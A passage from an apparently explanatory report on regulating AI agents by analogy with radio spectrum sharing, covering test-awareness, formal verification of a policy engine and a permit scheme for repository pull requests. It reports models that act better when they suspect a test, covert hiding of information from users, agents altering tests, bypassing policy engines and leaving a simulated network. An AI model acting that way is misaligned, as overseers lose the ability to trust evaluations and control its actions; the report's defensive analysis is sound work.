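**Models that recognise tests.** If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it can pass any number of tests and still behave badly in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Models were better at telling tests from real use in transcripts of agents than in chats, which makes agents harder to certify.

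That experiment asked for a judgement, so it doesn't show that models change their behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Training reduced the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, from 13 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and in experiments that varied this belief, they took fewer covert actions when they held it. The improvement in real use may therefore be smaller than the figures suggest. Both studies used models that are now old, and more capable ones are probably better at spotting tests.

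The effect on the 3/n rule can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and never breaks a rule in those. If $q$ is its violation rate when it thinks the situation is real, only the unrecognised tests provide any information, and the limit becomes

$$q \le \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 90 percent of tests ($r = 0.9$), the true failure rate after 300 clean runs could be 10 percent instead of 1. If it recognises 99 percent, the 300 runs rule out almost nothing.

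Models can also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5's reasoning in AISI's replays suggested. An agent that thinks real people are part of a test may treat them worse. More realistic tests could make models less likely to recognise a test, but they might also make models more likely to mistake real use for one, because a model that has met very realistic tests has more reason to doubt that a real situation is real.

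### What a proof about a policy engine covers

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. Engineers describe the engine and its rules mathematically, then have a computer check a proof that a specified bad outcome can never occur. The proof covers every possible sequence of actions in the description, so the 3/n limit does not apply. It also remains valid after a model update because it covers anything the model might attempt.

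Such guarantees can be specific. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other properties of Tether, that data labeled "Secret" never leaves the local network and that an agent can't gain administrator rights once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. No amount of testing could establish either property as firmly as a proof does.

Both proofs depend on correct labels, much as a policy engine in a DFS device would have depended on the radar detector. Neither proof covers the software that works out what each command does. To test that software, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations and worked out what Tether should decide for each. They then carried out each chain with real commands, chosen at random from equivalent options, and compared Tether's decisions with the expected ones. This and the red-team test exposed several gaps. For example, an early version did not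 properly track hard links, which give one file a second name. Because this software is checked only by testing, the sampling problem applies to it too.

The proofs also take for granted the software beneath it, including the operating system, the program that records system calls and the proxy that holds back network traffic. A certificate would have to specify the versions of these programs, because an update to the operating system could add a way of moving data that Tether doesn't track. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer apply to the updated system.

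People still have to write the right rules and properties. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, and Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. A monitor of this kind also cannot guarantee that the agent will finish its work, since an engine that refused everything would still satisfy most security properties.

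Finally, a customer needs evidence that the verified engine is the one running. The Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, a standard for such evidence, in August 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, describes it as "hardware-attested", which generally means that a chip signs a statement about the software on the machine. Such a statement could expose an operator who had switched off or replaced the engine. But as Koch notes, proof that a safeguard ran doesn't prove that the agent was safe, since an engine such as Tether can't determine whether a permitted edit to a program is malicious.

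## Which parts of the radio scheme carry over to AI agents

A SAS can decide whether a base station may transmit because radio rules depend on a few measurable quantities and harm follows from power and distance. Also, nobody may transmit without legal authority, and each station has one location and one owner. AI agents meet these conditions on some shared systems but not on others.

| Condition | Cloud computing account | Public website | Code repository |
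|---|---|---|---|
| A few measurable quantities | Yes: processor time, storage, spending | For requests, but not for the truth of a post | For number and size of changes, but not for quality |
| Harm that software can calculate | Roughly, below full capacity | Load only | Load only, mainly reviewers' time |
| No action without authority | Yes, from the provider | Only if the owner requires a login | Yes, from the project or its host |
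| One responsible owner | Usually a paying customer | Often unknown | An account, perhaps one of many |

### Where the conditions hold

**Measurement.** Cloud companies already measure processor time and storage to bill their customers, so a rule such as "no more than 100 processors at once" is as easy to check as a limit on a radio's transmit power. A website can also count an agent's requests, but it can't measure whether a product review is honest. Software can limit how much agents do on such sites, but people still have to judge much of the content.

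**Calculating harm.** Load on a computer system adds up much as radio interference does, but the damage can rise suddenly. On 17 August 2026, the code host GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours, which began when traffic reached a new peak and one component failed to scale with it. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that the pressure spread to other services, and that errors in some of them made client software resend its requests, which added more traffic. Adding up every user's load could have predicted the peak but not this chain of failures, so a limit on load would need to be well below full capacity.

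GitHub does not blame agents for the outage, but it reports that monthly commits (saved sets of changes) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Agents probably account for a good part of that growth. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of proposed changes that began as an agent's draft rose from 17 percent in March to over 40 percent in September.

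Harmful content cannot be added up this way. One malicious line of code in a popular program can do more damage than a thousand useless proposals, and the damage does not weaken with distance, because every computer that installs the program gets the same line.

Anyone with a transmitter can use a radio band, so regulators have to forbid unauthorized transmission and certify devices that limit themselves. A code repository has an owner who can reject an agent's change before it takes effect, so the owner doesn't need to trust the agent's own controls for changes submitted there. Certification is more useful for behavior the owner cannot observe, such as whether the agent is also e-mailing the maintainers.

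However, an owner has authority only over its own system. If an agent sends one unwanted proposal to each of 10,000 projects, each project receives only one, and nobody counts the total unless the projects share a host. An owner also cannot fine an operator, only block it.

The part of the shared system an agent acts on matters more than its physical location, which is rarely relevant. The system's owner can identify that part exactly. For example, a repository records every file that a proposal would change, while a Spectrum Access System (SAS) has to rely on radios' registered coordinates. It is harder to establish who owns an agent. Limiting each operator instead of each copy of an agent is practical for paying cloud customers, but much less so for strangers on a public website, who can open many free accounts.

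### Sorting rules by what a machine can decide

In April 2026 Koch proposed criteria for deciding which rules software should enforce while an agent runs. The relevant facts must be observable before the action. The rule must be determinate, giving a clear answer without open-ended judgement, and time-sensitive, meaning that a later review would come too late. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and has not tested them on working agents.

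The table applies them to six rules. Koch's own example is the one about purchases.

| Rule | Observable beforehand? | Determinate? | Time-sensitive? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two open proposals per operator | Yes, if the operator is known | Yes | Yes, because reviewers lose time | Software |
| No purchase above €5,000 without a person's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software stops the order until a person approves it |
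| No change to the release script without a maintainer's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software, once the maintainer has approved |
| No misleading messages to maintainers | The text is, but its truth may not be | No | Yes | People; software can limit the recipients |
| No malicious code | The code is, but its purpose may not be | No | Yes | People, with help from automated scans |
| Explain changes clearly | Yes | No | No | People, during ordinary review |

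Koch also recommends writing each rule as seven items: who acts, the type of action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the record it leaves, and who is responsible. For the release script, the condition is that a named maintainer has approved the change, the decision is to allow or deny it, and the record is a signed log entry. Nobody can state the condition for "no malicious code" precisely enough for a policy engine to evaluate.

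That rule is also urgent, so leaving it to a later audit would be dangerous. Koch sends ambiguous, high-impact decisions to people. A project can support this with a determinate rule that no change takes effect until a maintainer approves it. Radio regulators similarly used numerical limits to stand in for "harmful interference". But reviewing changes takes maintainers' time, and agents can submit more proposals than maintainers have time to review.

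### An illustration: agents that propose changes to a repository

Suppose volunteers maintain a popular open-source program and can spend ten hours a week reviewing outsiders' proposals, which GitHub calls pull requests. The design below, an untested illustration, adapts the radio scheme to their project.

GitHub already offers one part of such a scheme. In June 2026, it began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests each user without write access may have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Schmalbach notes in *GitHub Is Capping the AI Pull Request Flood* that requests from coding agents count towards the cap. GitHub also extended the setting to let organisations manage it centrally for all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

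The cap limits how many proposals each user can have open, but not the total. If 50 operators each have two open, the volunteers have 100 to review. The cap also doesn't limit how quickly a user can submit proposals. If reviewers close every proposal within an hour, an operator with a cap of two can submit 48 a day. Drafts don't count toward the cap, according to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*.

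The design therefore adds a limit on the total, as a SAS does for interference. Let $m_i$ be the expected review time of proposal $i$ and $H$ the time available for agents' proposals each week. The permit service admits new proposals only while

$$\sum_i m_i \le H$$

The volunteers have 600 minutes a week and reserve 200 for people who work without agents, so $H$ is 400. The service estimates that each proposal takes five minutes plus one minute for every ten changed lines. A 150-line proposal therefore takes 20 minutes, and the project can accept 20 of that size a week. Without the total limit, the 100 proposals from 50 operators would take 2,000 minutes, five times the 400 available. The service awards half the places by lottery and half according to how many of an operator's past proposals the maintainers accepted.

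| Part | In this design | What could be built now | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | One proposal of up to 200 lines, in named folders | All of it | A very small change can still be malicious |
| Expiry | 48 hours to submit; the proposal closes if the operator ignores a reviewer's question for seven days | All of it | An agent can reply promptly without answering the question |
| Facts checked | Operator, files, number of lines, test results | Everything except reliable proof of the operator's identity | One operator can use several accounts |
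| Total load | 400 minutes of review a week | A limit based on rough estimates | Short but obscure code takes longer than predicted |
| Certified part | A gateway that submits proposals and signs the operator's name and the agent's version | The software, but someone would have to write the tests for it | An operator can submit through an ordinary account instead |
| Penalty | A 30-day ban for the operator and loss of a deposit | A ban on one account | The operator can return under another name |

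The repository should run the project's tests itself instead of accepting the gateway's report, because the agent may have altered the tests. If the permit service breaks down, the design fails closed, so agents cannot submit anything new, but existing proposals stay open. Failing closed is easier to accept here than in CBRS, where it can cut off a customer's internet service.

Identity is the biggest weakness. The 200 minutes set aside for people are an incentive to hide the use of an agent, and the repository has no reliable way to tell. The penalty has the same problem. If a ban costs an operator $L$ but a new account costs only $c$, the ban deters no more than a loss of

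$$\min(L, c)$$

A deposit raises $c$, but it also burdens students and other newcomers with little money.

The design also does little against an attacker who has already gained trust. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that recent restrictions address the volume of contributions but not this problem. The malicious releases in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks came from developer accounts that were already trusted, so a limit on outsiders would not have stopped either attack.

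Exemptions make the problem worse. GitHub lets maintainers exempt up to 100 trusted users from its cap on open pull requests per user. Choinière left the exemption list empty for the mapping-software project GRASS so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account (*GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026).

### What the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge rewarded

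Operators would probably adjust their agents to whatever a permit service rewards. DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2), a contest that ran from 2016 to 2019, tested what happens when radio networks choose their own strategies under a scoring system, with no SAS to assign frequencies.

Each match had five teams, each with a network of ten radios. The networks shared a band inside Colosseum, a test system that connected 128 radios and simulated the signal paths between them. A network earned points by delivering voice, video and files quickly and reliably enough. The networks also exchanged their planned frequencies, radio locations and estimates of their own performance over a separate wired channel.

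The scoring tied each network's result to the weakest one. Let $s_i$ be the points network $i$ earned in a given second, and let $\theta$ be a threshold. Its match score for that second was

$$S_i=\begin{cases}s_i & \text{if every network is above }\theta\\ \min_j s_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the networks earn 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40. All five score 40. If the leader gives up some spectrum, lowering its earnings to 75 and raising the weakest network's to 55, the leader's score rises to 75, so it gains by helping the weakest network. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction* (2020), a paper from another competitor, concludes that no team could win "simply by being greedy".

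The final round changed that incentive, because a team's tournament points depended on its rank in each match. According to Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, a network that jammed all the others would at worst cause a draw, since everyone would receive the same low score, whereas a considerate network could finish last.

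When Zylinium's members saw in practice matches that rivals were taking more than their share of spectrum, they added two aggressive modes. In one, the network used much more spectrum than it needed in order to disrupt other teams. In the other, several of its radios transmitted at once, which increased each radio's power and the interference it caused. The network became aggressive once the weakest team reached 75 percent of the threshold, and backed off if that team fell below this level. In one practice match, its spectrum use jumped from 7 to 17 megahertz of a 20-megahertz band. Because the scoring rewarded accommodating only teams below the threshold, the network still avoided their channels while aggressive, but ignored requests from teams above it.

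Zylinium had a reason to stress other teams' aggression, since it partly blamed its third place on recognizing that aggression too late, but the winners' account supports Zylinium's. Shea, in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, lists "channels to jam" among the settings that the winning team, GatorWings, could adapt. Shea adds that teams above the threshold did not have to report their true scores, and concludes that "reward structure drives spectrum sharing behaviors". DARPA (2019) instead praised the top three teams for "skillfully collaborating", and the radios did collaborate, but they also competed when that raised their scores more.

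SC2 is weaker evidence about machine learning. DARPA credited GatorWings with using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Shea reports that rivals changed their strategies so quickly in the final weeks that the trained algorithm could not keep up, and the team switched to hand-written rules. The aggressive modes Zylinium describes were also hand-written. The contest therefore mostly shows how designers respond to a score, though a learning system pursuing the same score would have the same incentives.

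The contest's technical results were promising. In the first year, DARPA (2017) found that the best networks could share with one other network, but sharing among three remained difficult. By the final, five networks shared a band, and according to RCR Wireless' *DARPA’s Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, DARPA said they fitted in 3.5 times as many signals as existing methods. How much the exchange of plans contributed is unclear, because the contest had no way to switch it off. In a simpler experiment in Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues' *SC2 CIL*, announcing channels in advance raised total throughput by 4 to 12 percent.

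Protecting incumbents was also easier than in a real band. Zylinium's radios almost entirely stopped transmitting when an incumbent reported too much interference, but television sets and most radars don't send such reports.

The scoring lesson applies to the repository design. Because half the places depend on past acceptances, operators would have a reason to submit trivial spelling corrections. If places depended on an operator's rank, an operator might gain by wasting reviewers' time on rivals' proposals. The service could copy SC2's threshold and cut everyone's allowance when the queue grew too long, but then an operator who did not care about the project could shut out everyone else by flooding the queue.

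Testing such rules on old proposals would not reveal these responses. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) has a similar limitation because it tests radar strategies on recorded signals, which cannot react to the radar.

### The case for the template, and its limits

The best argument for the radio template is that shared systems need limits even if every agent is well behaved. Fifty agents that each send a useful proposal can overwhelm a volunteer as easily as fifty careless ones, and training a single model can't control how many proposals arrive in total. A person or service has to count the proposals, and can reduce the load more easily if agents' permissions expire.

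*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends checks outside the model. These work whatever the reason for an agent's misbehaviour, just as a power limit applies to a radio whether a trained algorithm or a hand-written rule picks its channel.

Critics can object that fixed permits suit agents badly because an agent's needs change during a task. The same paper acknowledges this and calls for permissions that adapt. The problem is much smaller for limits on load, because the repository can refuse a 21st proposal without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

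An agent can have more ways around its rules than a radio does. A radio interferes mainly through its antenna, but an agent may have e-mail, a browser and the ability to write programs, some of which may bypass the policy engine. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can themselves lead agents to take routes nobody anticipated. In the AISI incident, agents with open internet access went far beyond their simulated network.

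The usual answer is to block every route except a few that software can check. Koch notes that a list of approved suppliers is far easier to enforce if a purchasing agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. This works well for a company that controls the agent's computer, but a volunteer maintainer doesn't control a stranger's agent and can only refuse what reaches the repository.

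Permits concentrate power in whoever issues them. The issuer could exclude a critic, favour its own agents or give in to political pressure. A failure would also affect everyone at once. GitHub's August outage, for example, disrupted logins, proposals and automated jobs together, and most CBRS stations now depend on one company.

Defenders of a permit service for load can point out that it doesn't need to judge content, and that each project could set its own limits and choose among several services. As in CBRS, longer permits would make outages less disruptive but slow revocation. SC2 suggests that networks can share spectrum without a central permission service, but DARPA wrote the rules, checked some of the reports and calculated the scores. Shea lists enforcement and certification among the problems the contest left unsolved.

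**Protection for incumbents.** Established users can cite safety when they want to avoid competition. NAB found real errors in the white space records, but it also represented stations with an interest in keeping newcomers out. GitHub lets a project restrict activity to previous contributors and collaborators for up to six months, and newcomers cannot become contributors during that time. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the projects Flue and tldraw refuse all outside pull requests and that their maintainers use their own agents instead.

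Maintainers can answer that they owe strangers no review. Vercel's AI SDK, a large project, had almost 800 pull requests waiting in late June 2026. Newcomers can also copy an open-source project and develop a separate version, an option they don't have with spectrum, though most users may stay with the original. A project that wants new contributors can reserve places for them, as the lottery in the repository design does, and let any exclusion expire unless the maintainers renew it with a public reason. CBRS has a similar safeguard in its general tier.
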